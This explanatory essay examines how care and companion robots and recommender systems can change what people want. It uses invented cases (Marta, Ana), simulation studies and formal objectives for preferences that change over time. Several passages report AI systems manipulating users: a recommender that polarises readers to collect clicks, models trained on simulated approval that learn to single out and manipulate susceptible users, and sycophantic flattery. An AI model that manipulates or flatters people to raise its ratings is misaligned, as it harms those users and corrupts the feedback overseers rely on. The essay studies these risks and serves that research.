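In the worked example, the test would settle part of the disagreement, but it wouldn't show how satisfied Marta ought to be. If she can no longer carry the basket, she has lost some practical independence, even if her satisfaction has risen. If she carries it as easily as before, the then-test's loss of 1 looks more like a memory error.

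### Learning, resignation, dependence or a new preference

When Marta stops ironing, at least four explanations are possible. She may have learned something, for example that the robot irons well enough if she hangs the shirts up damp. She may be resigned, still wanting to iron but no longer expecting the chance. She may be dependent on the robot, or she may really prefer a free Sunday.

| Explanation | If the robot offers to carry the basket while she irons | During two weeks without the robot | In the skill test |
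|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Declines, but changes her mind if the robot starts doing it badly | Irons, because her reason for stopping has gone | Does as well as before |
| Resignation | Accepts, perhaps with relief | Goes back to ironing and enjoys it | Does as well as before, or is a little out of practice |
| Dependence | May want to accept but can't manage | Struggles with jobs she used to do | Does worse than before, and worse than similar people without a robot |
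| New preference | Declines, even if the robot does it badly | Irons as little as possible, or finds another way | Does as well as before |

Real cases will often have mixed causes. Marta may have lost the strength for the stairs and also stopped caring about collars, and the weakness may be why she stopped caring. One possible source of response shift that Vanier and colleagues list is *adaptive preferences*, which people form by unconsciously adjusting what they want to the options they have. If Marta has resigned herself in this way, she will turn down the offer to iron just as firmly as someone who has freely changed her mind. A longer trial of the old routine might revive the wish, but it might also create a new one.

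Learning is also hard to separate from a new preference. Marta may always have valued pleasant Sundays and only now discovered how pleasant they are without ironing. Similarly, De Graaf found that future users were more open to a robot if they expected it to be less sociable, yet most of the people still being interviewed after six months with a Karotz valued its sociability above its usefulness. They may have changed what they wanted or discovered something they already liked, or the people who disliked a talkative robot may have dropped out by then.

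*Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods* suggests that interviewers ask people to explain their choices, and check their memory by asking about events they described at the start. It also warns that response shift may go undetected in people who can't reflect on their answers or put them into words. That will include some people with dementia. An evaluator may be able to find out what they do and what they can still do, but not whether what they want has changed.

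## Finding the feedback loop between user reactions and robot behaviour

A comparison group can show roughly how much robots like Marta's change people, but not whether the robots' learning contributed. To find that out, someone has to trace what the company records of Marta's reactions, what it changes in the robot as a result, and how the changed robot affects her next reaction. If her reactions lead to changes in the robot that then affect her, there is a feedback loop.

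Most of the research on such loops concerns recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, news or products to show someone. This research describes two kinds of loop. In a self-confirming loop, the system treats choices it has shaped as evidence of what people like. In a steering loop, the system scores higher by changing what people like. A company's system can have a self-confirming loop even if the company never rewards it for influencing people.

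### Self-confirming loops

The basic work on both loops consists of simulations from 2017 to 2021. The simulated systems were far simpler than current ones, so the mechanisms matter more than the numbers.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 people who each chose one item at every step, guided by their own fixed tastes and by how high the system had ranked each item. When the recommender was trained only once, people with similar tastes made slightly more similar choices for a while, then went back to normal. When it was retrained at every step on the latest choices, people's choices grew more alike than their tastes justified, and they got no more benefit from them. This happened with all four ordinary kinds of recommender tested. The people who benefited least tended to be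 those whose choices had converged most.

The same mistake can spoil a test of new software. If a company uses old logs to check which new version best predicts people's choices, the test will favour the version most like the one that produced the logs.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a user whose tastes also change. She saw five items at a time from a pool of 100. For about half of the items, clicking on one raised her interest in it and passing over it lowered her interest. For the rest, the effects were reversed. Every recommender except one that chose at random soon narrowed both what she saw and what she liked most to the same five items. Her interests drifted even with random recommendations, but much more slowly. A system that knew her current interests perfectly narrowed them faster than systems that had to learn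 them, so better prediction made the problem worse. Steady random exploration and a growing supply of new items slowed the drift. In the simulation, her interest in the items she came to like could rise without limit, whereas a real person would presumably get bored eventually.

### Steering loops

In that simulation, the user's tastes drifted fastest when the recommender ignored what she liked now and picked the items whose appeal to her would grow fastest. This strategy also earned the most clicks in the long run. Jiang and colleagues gave the recommender that rule, but a system can also find such a strategy by trial and error.

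Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender to collect as many clicks as possible over 30 political articles. At each step it showed a simulated reader a left-wing, centrist or right-wing article. A strongly left-wing reader started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other kinds. Kasirzadeh and Evans also assumed that seeing an article from the opposing side made readers more partisan, and so more likely to click on articles from their own side.

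The recommender learned to exploit this. With a left-wing reader, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the reader's politics. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, although the reader seldom clicked on them, and for the second half it collected clicks on left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. It didn't try this with centrists, since it couldn't polarise them in this simulation.

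A crude alternative recommended at random for ten articles, then stuck with whatever had worked best, and it earned about as many clicks. Removing the manipulation would therefore have reduced clicks very little, but training kept producing it.

Rewarding a system only for the next click can still leave it with an incentive to change its users, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They simulated a news recommender that learned only to predict the current click. Showing readers a topic made them more interested in it, and readers who disliked what they saw drifted away. In one version, the researchers ran 20 copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Predictions became more accurate, but readers' interests also changed faster and further, and the audience shrank more quickly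 towards a single type of reader. Although each copy still learned only to predict the current click, the selection between copies favoured those whose earlier actions had made their readers easier to predict.

A robot company that keeps whichever software version earns the most renewals does something similar. This is only an analogy, because a company makes a few such choices a year and Krueger and colleagues' program made one every ten steps. Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the copies between environments, so that none could benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in two very simple test problems but not in the news simulation.

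### What happened with real users

The simulations can't show how easily real people change. Three laboratory experiments in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) found that a system can distort the ratings it learns from. People's ratings of television programmes they had just watched moved towards the rating a recommender had shown them. The effect was weaker when people thought the recommender was unreliable. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, a later paper by the same group, points out that the distorted ratings then become inputs to the system. Showing the recommendation as a graphic instead of a number reduced the distortion, but no design removed it. A robot that says "You'll love this one" and later asks for a score would have the same problem, whether or not the owner's enjoyment had changed.

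On a live platform, the feedback loop can make a feature do the opposite of what it was meant to do. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record videos telling people to go to sleep. For about a week, it ranked these videos higher between one and five in the morning for a random tenth of its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The platform boosted at most one reminder per person, and only 18% of the first group received any. Even so, the group's night-time use rose by 14.75%, and eight weeks later it was still 3.6% higher than the others'.

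Luo and colleagues argue that people's reactions to the celebrities retrained the recommender. After the campaign, it kept showing the group more videos about games, anime and sport, and fewer about books. They think it had detected tastes that its earlier recommendations had missed. People also played a larger share of what they were shown in almost every category, which could mean that the videos suited them better or that they now wanted more video. A care robot could get into the same loop. If it suggests bed at eleven and Marta replies with ten minutes of chat, software that counts conversation as success will learn to talk to her at eleven.

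Feed algorithms can also change people's opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on either the algorithm's feed or a chronological one. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on increased their use of X and moved their views on policy and current events slightly in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations. It didn't change which party they identified with or how they felt about the other side.

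Switching the algorithm off for people who had been using it changed none of these views. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow activists' accounts, and they kept following them afterwards. The people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have been different to begin with. If the first explanation is right, turning off a robot's learning might not undo its influence, because the routines it helped set up would remain.

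Other experiments found little or no effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues cite a large study during the 2020 American election in which replacing the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes. The University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* describes a test on a custom-built version of the site, in which slanted recommendations had little impact on people's political beliefs. Participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, so the test is weak evidence about the effects of a year of daily use.

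Some researchers have studied live feedback loops with real people. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) combines simulations with experiments in which rankings changed as hundreds of participants used them. It concludes that rewarding engagement and personalization amplifies extremism and polarization.

The simulations show that a learning system can learn to steer people, but they assume a rule for how people change. The experiments measure real people and mostly show that platforms influence them. None shows that a platform's system changed what people wanted because doing so raised its score. X's feed influenced opinions, for example, but the algorithm might have promoted the same posts even if nobody's opinions could change.

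### Language models trained on approval

Companion robots increasingly run on language models, which developers train partly on people's judgements of their answers. Krueger and colleagues noted in 2020 that any system trained on human feedback could improve its score by making people easier to please. The best-documented result of this training so far is flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people comparing two answers tended to prefer the one that matched their own views, and sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

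In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it made the chatbot too flattering. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened other training that kept flattery in check. Trials with users had looked good, but some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with either a flattering or a more critical model. Those who got flattery became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the answers higher and were more willing to use the model again, so a company that trained on those ratings would get more flattery.

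In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues trained language models on the approval of simulated users. When only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate that 2% while behaving properly with everyone else. This is the most worrying result for care settings. Real people may be harder to identify and win over, but if a companion robot manipulated the few residents with poor memory, the care home's average scores would still look fine.

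### Cards or music

Suppose Marta has a companion robot that suggests one activity each evening, either cards or music. She accepts 55% of the card offers and 45% of the music offers. In the first month, the robot offers the two equally often. From then on, it matches each month's offers to the previous month's acceptances. If 55% of the offers she accepted were for cards, then 55% of the next month's offers are for cards.

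Each month, the ratio of card evenings to music evenings grows by a factor of 55/45, or about 1.22. By the eleventh month the ratio is (55/45)¹¹, or about 9 to 1. From the log, Marta now appears to prefer cards by 90 to 10, although her actual preference is still 55 to 45. She has lost most of her music evenings, while her overall acceptance rate has risen only from 50% to 54%.

Now suppose that doing something makes her like it more. Every time she accepts an activity, her chance of accepting it in future rises by half a percentage point, and every refusal lowers it by the same amount. With 30 evenings a month, and her chances updated at the end of each month, the averages are:

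| Month | Cards as a share of accepted evenings, if her liking is fixed | The same share, if her liking changes | Her acceptance rates for cards and music, if her liking changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% and 45% |
| 4 | 69% | 73% | 58% and 43% |
| 7 | 80% | 90% | 64% and 41% |
| 11 | 90% | 99% | 88% and 40% |

A log that shows only that 90% of the robot's offers were cards could come from either case. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to divide acceptances by offers. If Marta still accepts 55% of card offers, the robot has only reduced the variety of her evenings. If she now accepts 64%, she has probably come to like cards more as well. The evaluator has to check early, because by month 11 of the second case the robot offers music about once every two months, too rarely to learn anything from her answers.

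Her tastes would have changed even if the robot had kept suggesting both activities equally often. Her acceptance rates would have reached about 70% and 30% by month 11, simply because she kept accepting one and refusing the other.

In both cases the robot follows the same rule whether or not Marta's tastes can change, so neither is steering. The robot could start steering if the company rewarded it for all her acceptances over a year and let it plan ahead. A nightly quiz that Marta accepts only 40% of the time at first, but quickly comes to like, might then bring more acceptances over the year than cards.

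### How a home differs from a feed

A robot gets much less data from one household than a video platform gets from one user. The platform that Luo and colleagues studied serves a typical user about 400 videos a day, while Marta's robot would need more than a year to make 400 suggestions. With so few suggestions, chance matters a lot. Even though Marta prefers cards, there is roughly a one in four chance that she would accept more music than cards in the first month, and the loop would start by favouring music. A company can make up for the shortage by pooling data from thousands of homes, but its robot would then treat Marta according to what worked on other people.

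Physical work is also slow. A robot can't try out a hundred ways of doing the laundry in an afternoon, so steering people's habits by trial and error in one home would probably take months. That gives people time to notice, although gradual change is easier to miss.

People can also argue with a robot. Marta can say she is sick of cards, which is more informative than swiping past a video. Her complaint protects her only if the software treats it as a reason to change what it offers. If the company only tries to reduce the number of complaints, the robot may learn to suggest cards when she is too tired to object.

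In other ways a robot has more power than a feed. It can leave the cards on the table and the radio in a cupboard, and it can shape routines that involve other people. If a neighbour starts coming round for cards on Thursdays, Marta can't go back to music just by changing a setting. The visits could do her a lot of good, or they could make permanent a routine that began only because she happened to accept cards several times in the first month.

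### Questions that locate a loop

An evaluator can look for a loop in a particular product by asking the company these questions:

- Which reactions does the company record, and could the robot have affected them? For ElliQ's availability score, the relevant reaction is whether the person responds, and being spoken to every morning may itself make someone more likely to respond.
- Does the log include what the robot offered, when, and what else it could have offered? A log of acceptances alone can't distinguish 55/45 from 90/10.
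- What changes as a result of the reactions? It may be the stored model of one person, a model shared by every robot, or the instructions that staff write by hand. If nothing changes, there is no loop, though the robot can still influence people.
- How long a period of results counts? The answer for the robot's own training may be one conversation, while the answer for the managers who choose between versions is a year of renewals. The longer period matters even if the robot itself is short-sighted.
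- Would the robot behave in the same way if people's preferences couldn't change? Kasirzadeh and Evans define their version of steering by this comparison, which is easy in a simulation and hard in a home. A practical warning sign is a robot that repeatedly does something people dislike and then scores unusually well, as when the news recommender showed left-wing readers right-wing articles.
- Do a few people react very differently from the rest? The evaluator should look at the highest scores as well as the complaints, since a person whom the robot has won over may be among its most satisfied users.

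The feedback loop through the company's updates is the easiest to overlook, because no one would find it by inspecting the robot. An evaluator has to ask for the company's release records to learn which versions it compared, how long it compared them, and what measure it used to choose one.

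## Choosing what the robot should optimise when preferences can change

A company that finds a feedback loop in its robot still has to decide what to reward the robot for. Because the robot can change what people want, the company must choose whether to use a person's ratings from before the change, from after it, or some mixture of the two. Carroll and colleagues worked through eight answers, which lead to very different robot behaviour even in a simple kitchen.

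Ana, another invented person, likes to cook. Each evening her new robot can do nothing, help her, or cook the whole dinner itself. After a single evening off, her ratings change for good:

| | Robot does nothing | Robot helps | Robot cooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana at first | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Ana once the robot has cooked | 0 | 0 | +3 |

Nobody changes this neatly, but the numbers make it possible to work out exactly what a robot would do under each objective.

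### A model in which ratings can change

Engineers often describe a robot's task as a Markov decision process. This lists the states the world can be in, the actions the robot can take, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a fixed reward for each step. In the version that Carroll and colleagues propose, the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, the person's evaluation can change too. It has five parts:

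- *S*, the states of the world. Ana's kitchen has only one: another evening with dinner to make.
- *A*, the actions: do nothing, help or cook.
- Θ, the set of ways in which the person might evaluate things. Each one is called θ, and Ana has two.
- *T*, the transitions, which give the chance of each next state and next θ, given the current state, the current θ and the action. If the robot cooks, Ana moves to her second θ and stays there.
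- *R*, the reward, which depends on θ as well as on what happens.

The main addition is that one action can change both the world and the person's preferences, so a dinner no longer has a single score. If the robot cooks on Monday, that dinner is worth −2 by Ana's Monday ratings and +3 by her Tuesday ratings.

θ covers everything about a person that affects her ratings, including moods and beliefs. Carroll and colleagues define it this broadly because current methods of learning from people can't reliably separate a preference from a passing state. A robot might record that Ana has gone off soup when she has only had a large lunch. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which deals with moral judgements that shift over time, accordingly distinguishes "legitimate" changes, which an AI system should follow, from "illegitimate" ones, which it might ignore. Ana's case is harder, because her change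 of mind is real.

### Influence compared with doing nothing

Whether the robot influenced Ana depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with an *inaction policy*, under which the robot does nothing at every step. A policy influences the person if it changes how her θ develops, or the probability of each way it might develop, compared with inaction. Cooking for Ana once influences her in this sense, but helping her doesn't, because she goes on liking to cook, as she would have done anyway.

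An objective creates an influence incentive whenever all its best policies influence the person, even as a side effect. Suppose the company rewarded the robot only for getting dinner on the table by seven, and the robot could do that only by cooking. Every best policy would then change Ana's mind, so the objective would create an influence incentive. This would not be *steering*, because her change of mind would add nothing to the score. An engineer who checks only for steering would miss this incentive.

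The comparison is harder to make in a real home. Even an idle robot in the kitchen can influence Ana, who may start to wonder why she is still peeling the potatoes herself. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can be hard to define in practice, and they advise more caution about influence in those cases.

### Why recording the preference is not enough

An engineer might simply treat Ana's current preference as one more fact about the world. The robot would store "Ana likes to cook" or "Ana likes a night off" alongside the contents of the fridge, and a single fixed reward function would depend on both.

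The robot would then know which Ana it was dealing with, but to complete the reward function, the engineer would still have to decide what number to give Monday's dinner. Using the preference stored on Monday as a neutral default gives −2, but it also adopts the real-time objective, the first of the eight, without arguing for it.

Carroll and colleagues also prove that, once someone has chosen an objective, an engineer can rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with fixed rewards, storing the full history in the state if necessary. The proof works for any objective, including bad ones, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

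### The eight objectives

In the table below, the evenings run from 0 to *H* − 1, where *H* is the horizon. The robot's action on evening *t* is a(t), Ana's evaluation that evening is θ(t), and θ(H) is her evaluation after the last evening. R(θ, a) is the rating Ana would give action a if her evaluation were θ, and Σ sums over all the evenings. Where chance is involved, the robot maximises the expected total.

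| Objective | What the robot maximises | What it does for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ R(θ(t), a(t)) | Always cooks, if the horizon is three evenings or more |
| Final | Σ R(θ(H), a(t)) | Always cooks, at any horizon |
| Initial | Σ R(θ(0), a(t)) | Always helps |
| Natural-shift | Σ R(θ, a(t)), averaged over the θ she would have had on evening *t* if the robot did nothing | Always helps |
| Constrained real-time | Σ R(θ(t), a(t)), using only policies that leave the course of θ as it would have been | Always helps |
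| Myopic | R(θ(t), a(t)) for this evening alone | Always helps |
| Privileged | Σ R(θ, a(t)) for one θ that the designer has chosen | Always helps or always cooks, depending on the choice |
| Unambiguous desirability with Pareto efficiency | No single total: every θ must do at least as well as under inaction, with no improvement left that costs no θ anything | Cooks on anything from none to a third of evenings, and otherwise helps |

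Six of the eight objectives can lead to a robot that always helps, which may make the problem look easier than it is. They agree only because of the particular numbers in the kitchen example, and small changes to the example would lead them to different behaviour.

### Ratings at the time and ratings in hindsight

The argument for *real-time reward* is that the person who lives through an evening should judge it. If the robot always helps, Ana's ratings add up to *H*. If it always cooks, she rates the first evening −2 and each later one 3. Helping gives the higher total over two evenings (2 to 1), but cooking does over three (4 to 3) and over 30 (85 to 30). According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that learn to collect clicks over a long period have roughly this objective.

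To stop a robot with a one-year horizon, Ana would have to rate the first dinner below −727. That makes it hard to defend the result by saying that she dislikes only one dinner, enjoys all the others, and would have rated the first far below −2 if she really hated the idea. If people could exaggerate their ratings to protect their current preferences, the later Ana could do so too, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the contest would never end.

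Adding up ratings also assumes that a point means the same to both Anas. Carroll and colleagues describe a person who rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0. Once influenced, he rates them 25 and 20. He still prefers to be left alone, but maximising real-time reward would mean influencing him at every step except the last, because he now rates both options higher. A home robot could similarly get higher ratings through *recalibration*, the kind of response shift in which the numbers change their meaning, without making anyone's evening better.

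*Final reward* uses only the ratings the person holds at the end, which is appealing because people often judge better in hindsight. Ana's robot would cook from the first evening, even with a horizon of one, because she would later rate that dinner +3. Her earlier objection isn't counted. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers after reading them. The chatbot can score well by persuading the reader through flattery or by leaving things out.

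### Holding people to their first ratings

*Initial reward* is meant to avoid this. It scores the robot only by the ratings Ana had when it arrived, so the robot seems to have no reason to change her ratings, and it always helps. Carroll and colleagues link this objective to a common two-stage method, in which engineers first learn what people approve of and then train a system against that fixed record.

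The drawback is *preference lock-in*. Suppose Ana spends a month with her sister, who does all the cooking, and comes home preferring an evening off. The robot keeps handing her the vegetable knife because cooking is still worth −2 in its record.

A robot may even have a reason to stop people finding out what they like. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the video game Overcooked, in which a person and a robot share a kitchen. The person can carry onions or deliver plates of soup, and doing either job makes her like it more. Suppose she starts out caring only about plates, but wanders into a far corner where she could easily pick up an onion on her way back. Carrying that one onion would move her halfway towards preferring onions, which would lower the robot's score by her original tastes. The robot that best optimises initial reward therefore blocks her way. Under real-time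 or final reward, the best robot would instead block her from the plates until she gave up and carried onions. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so she would have more to enjoy if she liked carrying onions.

Updating the record regularly helps only if people are free to change in the meantime. If a robot had kept the player away from the onions for a year and then asked her again, she might still say she prefers plates.

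Optimising initial reward can also change people in ways they come to hate. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, even though he knows it might not make him happy. His AI assistant could push him into it. By his original ratings, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him one, although once he is a poet he hates it and rates every day −10. Optimising real-time reward gives the right result here, because the assistant leaves him alone.

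*Natural-shift reward* is meant to allow for growth. It scores each evening by the ratings the person would have had by then if the robot had done nothing. If Ana would have tired of cooking after ten evenings anyway, the robot would help for ten evenings and then take over. But the company would have to estimate how people's ratings would have changed without the robot, and the robot could not help people become better judges than they would have been without it. It doesn't protect Derek either, because he would have gone on longing to be a poet without the assistant, so the assistant still pushes him.

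### Forbidding influence altogether

*Constrained real-time reward* lets the robot maximise the ratings Ana gives at the time, but only with policies that leave her evaluation developing exactly as it would have otherwise. This works well in the kitchen, where it rules out cooking and the robot helps every evening.

This works only because helping Ana doesn't change her preferences. If an evening of help made her even slightly fonder of cooking, the robot couldn't help her either. Carroll and colleagues found that in most of their examples, doing nothing was the only policy this objective allowed. Roomba owners changed their habits and furniture for a machine that only vacuumed, so a household robot under this rule would probably have to do nothing.

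### Why long horizons favour influence

Ana's robot starts to cook when its horizon reaches three evenings. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about real-time reward. It applies under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and nothing happens by chance.
- The person has two possible evaluations, and a particular action, which the robot can reach, moves her from the first to the second.
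- She can't go back.
- The robot's average reward per step in the long run would be higher after the change than the best it could average without the change.

Under these conditions, every optimal policy influences Ana once the horizon is long enough, because the loss from changing her occurs once while the gain recurs at every step. Her long-run average is 3 if the robot changes her and 1 if it doesn't. Even if she rated the first dinner −100, the robot would cook if its horizon were at least 52 evenings.

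None of these conditions concerns whether the change is good for her. They are also stricter than real life, where people react unpredictably and sometimes change back, so we can't use the theorem to calculate how far ahead a real household robot can plan before it becomes dangerous. But the theorem does imply that a strong initial objection offers little protection against a robot that plans for years.

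A longer horizon doesn't always favour influence. It can give a robot time to influence people in ways it otherwise couldn't, and more time to benefit from doing so, but it can also make the robot account for later drawbacks. In one example from the paper, the changed person's ratings start high and fall by a point at each step. Influencing him is the best policy only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so an evaluator who tested the system at horizons of 5 and 20 would miss the problem.

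### Why short horizons are not safe either

*Myopic reward* uses the shortest possible horizon. A robot that considers only tonight gains nothing by making Ana easier to please tomorrow, so it helps her.

But some influence earns a reward immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, where a misleading headline gets a click now but leaves the reader disillusioned with everything recommended later. A system with a one-step horizon doesn't take that later effect into account. Suppose that Ana's robot can also make a very rich dinner. She would rate it +2 on the night, but it would give her such bad heartburn that she would rate everything the robot did at 0 from then on. A myopic robot would serve the dinner immediately, since 2 is more than the 1 it gets for helping.

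Looking one evening further ahead changes this, because the rich dinner followed by a 0 gives 2, while helping tonight and serving the rich dinner tomorrow gives 3. A robot that makes a new two-evening plan every day therefore keeps postponing the rich dinner and never serves it, whereas one that plans to a fixed date, such as the end of the lease, serves it on the last night.

YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues warn that this could make slower kinds of influence worthwhile, such as encouraging addictive use. A company that changes the horizon to remove one problem therefore has to check whether the change has caused others.

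A system can also be less short-sighted than it appears. Suppose the robot chooses each evening's action by predicting which one makes Ana most likely to renew. It compares only tonight's options, but the prediction covers months. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps retraining such a system on the system's own results, and its predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the policy that long-term planning would have produced.

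Recent papers on language models add to the case against optimising over short horizons. *Position* (2026), which argues for training these models to serve people's well-being, describes how training on approval of the next reply rewards agreement and validation even at the expense of the person's longer-term interests. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) says that current training considers only immediate preferences and doesn't penalise their deterioration over time. It proposes turning long-term measures, such as signs that users are losing skills, into constraints or rewards. For a companion robot, the constraint looks safer to me, because a robot rewarded for signs of a skill might learn to produce those signs without the skill.

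As a compromise, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a system to maximise only its immediate reward, but including in that reward an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Someone would assess the plan Ana's robot had for tonight, including its likely effects on later evenings, before seeing how she reacted. In the paper's model, this removes the system's incentive to control later rewards, so the robot would gain nothing from making Ana easier to please next week. The system can still gain by misleading the overseer, and the method doesn't prevent flattery, which is rewarded immediately. The overseer also has to decide whether to go by Ana's ratings from before or after her preferences change.

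### Choosing one version of the person

Under *privileged reward*, the designer makes that decision openly by picking one evaluation as the correct one, such as what the person would want if she were well informed and calm. There is nothing wrong with the result if the designer picks well, but the designer can't use mathematics to determine which evaluation is correct.

Carroll and colleagues make this point with two examples. In one, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he hates at first but welcomes once he believes them. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana off the sofa, which she hates when tired but welcomes once she is energetic. The two problems have the same numbers, so any formula that uses only the numbers must give the same answer for both. Yet most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana. Likewise, if "cooks" meant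 "gets her out for a walk" in Ana's case, her ratings of −2 and then +3 would look like a success.

A designer could also give weight to both versions of Ana. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of her past, present and future values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) cite this in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* as part of the case against freezing people's preferences. If the earlier Ana's ratings have weight *w* and the later Ana's have weight 1 − *w*, an evening of cooking is worth 3 − 5*w* and an evening of help is worth *w*. Cooking wins if *w* is below a half, and helping wins if it is above. With equal weights, which look fairest, the two options tie and the robot has no basis for choosing between them. The designer would need a moral argument to justify any particular weights.

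### Giving every version a veto

The last objective doesn't require choosing between versions of the person's preferences. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every evaluation the person could come to have. Among such policies, the robot must use one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that none of the others is better by one evaluation and at least as good by all the rest.

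Suppose the robot cooks on *c* of 30 evenings and helps on the others. By the earlier Ana's ratings, this is worth (30 − *c*) − 2*c*, or 30 − 3*c*, which is at least zero when *c* is 10 or less. By the later Ana's ratings, it is worth 3*c*, which is never negative. The robot may therefore cook on up to a third of evenings. Doing nothing every evening fails the efficiency test, because helping is better by the earlier Ana's ratings and no worse by the later Ana's.

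This leaves eleven acceptable values of *c*, from 0 to 10, and no way to choose among them, since each extra dinner is better for one Ana and worse for the other. More importantly, the objective allows ten dinners although one is enough to change her, because it limits only how much each Ana can lose by her own ratings, not how much the robot changes her. After the change, she would like the robot to cook every evening, but her earlier ratings still limit it to ten dinners. So she could end up with both the influence and some of the lock-in.

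It can also be far too cautious. Suppose that if the robot ever burned Ana, she would come to rate both its help and its cooking −1. Because the robot *could* burn her, this third Ana has a veto even if the burn never happens, and she accepts only doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no action passes, people should reconsider whether to build the system. That seems excessive for a cooking robot, because almost any useful machine could produce someone who regrets it.

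### What Carroll and colleagues conclude

The researchers tested the objectives on five small examples, including Bob, Diana, the poet and clickbait. In their judgement, only the constrained objective and unambiguous desirability avoided clearly undesirable behaviour in all five, and these two did so mostly by doing nothing. They therefore concluded that every objective is either too permissive or too cautious.

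Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements of what is undesirable are their own. Their five invented cases show that an objective sometimes fails, which is all the argument needs, but not how often it would fail in real homes. They also assume that the designer knows every evaluation a person might have and how each action would change it. A real company knows much less, so it is in a worse position to choose an objective.

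They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. If a friend cooks for Ana once, sees that she minds, and asks before doing it again, the friend isn't maximising any of the eight totals.

### Replies and later formal work

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, agree that a robot following unambiguous desirability would often do nothing. They argue that influence is natural and that designers should govern it rather than try to eliminate it. In their proposal, a system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change her. For example, it mustn't make her beliefs less accurate, and she must be able to endorse the result afterwards. The later Ana would endorse the cooking, so the endorsement condition has the same weakness as final reward and needs the other limits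 too.

The limit most relevant to Ana is a budget for influence. The designer measures how far her preferences are from where they would have been under a baseline policy, adds this up over time, and sets a maximum for the total. The designer also caps the distance at any one step. Suppose the two Anas are a distance of 1 apart and the budget for 30 evenings is 10. The robot could cook for the first time on the 20th evening, and Ana would be different for the remaining ten. The budget would delay the change, but the change would still be permanent. A cap of less than 1 would prevent it. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on how fast preferences shift, but their formula limits how far they have shifted at any moment, so a slow change would eventually reach the cap too.

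Both limits depend on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for an educational system it might be a human tutor. If the baseline for Ana were a hired cook, who would have changed her mind just as quickly, the robot's cooking would count as no influence. They leave the baseline, the measure of distance and the size of the limits open, so their framework could help people write rules, but a company could not yet apply it as one. They also suggest that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, which would exempt a robot vacuum from most of them.

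Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, study lock-in with a model of people whose personal assistants slowly learn their values. At each step, the assistant's record moves a fraction λ of the way towards the person's current values. Her values move a fraction α towards the assistant's record and a fraction *w* towards the values that suit her circumstances. The full model adds friends and random exploration. Without these, if the values that suit her circumstances shift by a steady amount *v* per step, the equations imply that her own values trail them by (*v*/*w*)(1 + α/λ).

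With *v* = 0.01 and *w* = 0.1, for instance, she trails by 0.1 without an assistant. An assistant with a pull of α = 0.2 and a slow learning rate of λ = 0.1 increases the gap to 0.3. With a faster rate of λ = 0.5, the gap is only 0.14. In practice, Ana's hands might gradually become too stiff for chopping while a robot with an outdated record keeps encouraging her to chop.

The model also allows what Tomašev and colleagues call trust traps. People use an assistant more when its record of their values is accurate, whether or not those values still suit their lives. An owner's values and the robot's record of them can therefore both fall behind the owner's life while usage stays high. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants which adapt faster reduce the risk of lock-in. Their model assumes that assistants pull people towards the past, so it can't show how strongly real ones do. Faster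 updating also wouldn't help with the first dinner, because a robot that updated overnight would record Ana's new preference and treat it as a reason to keep cooking.

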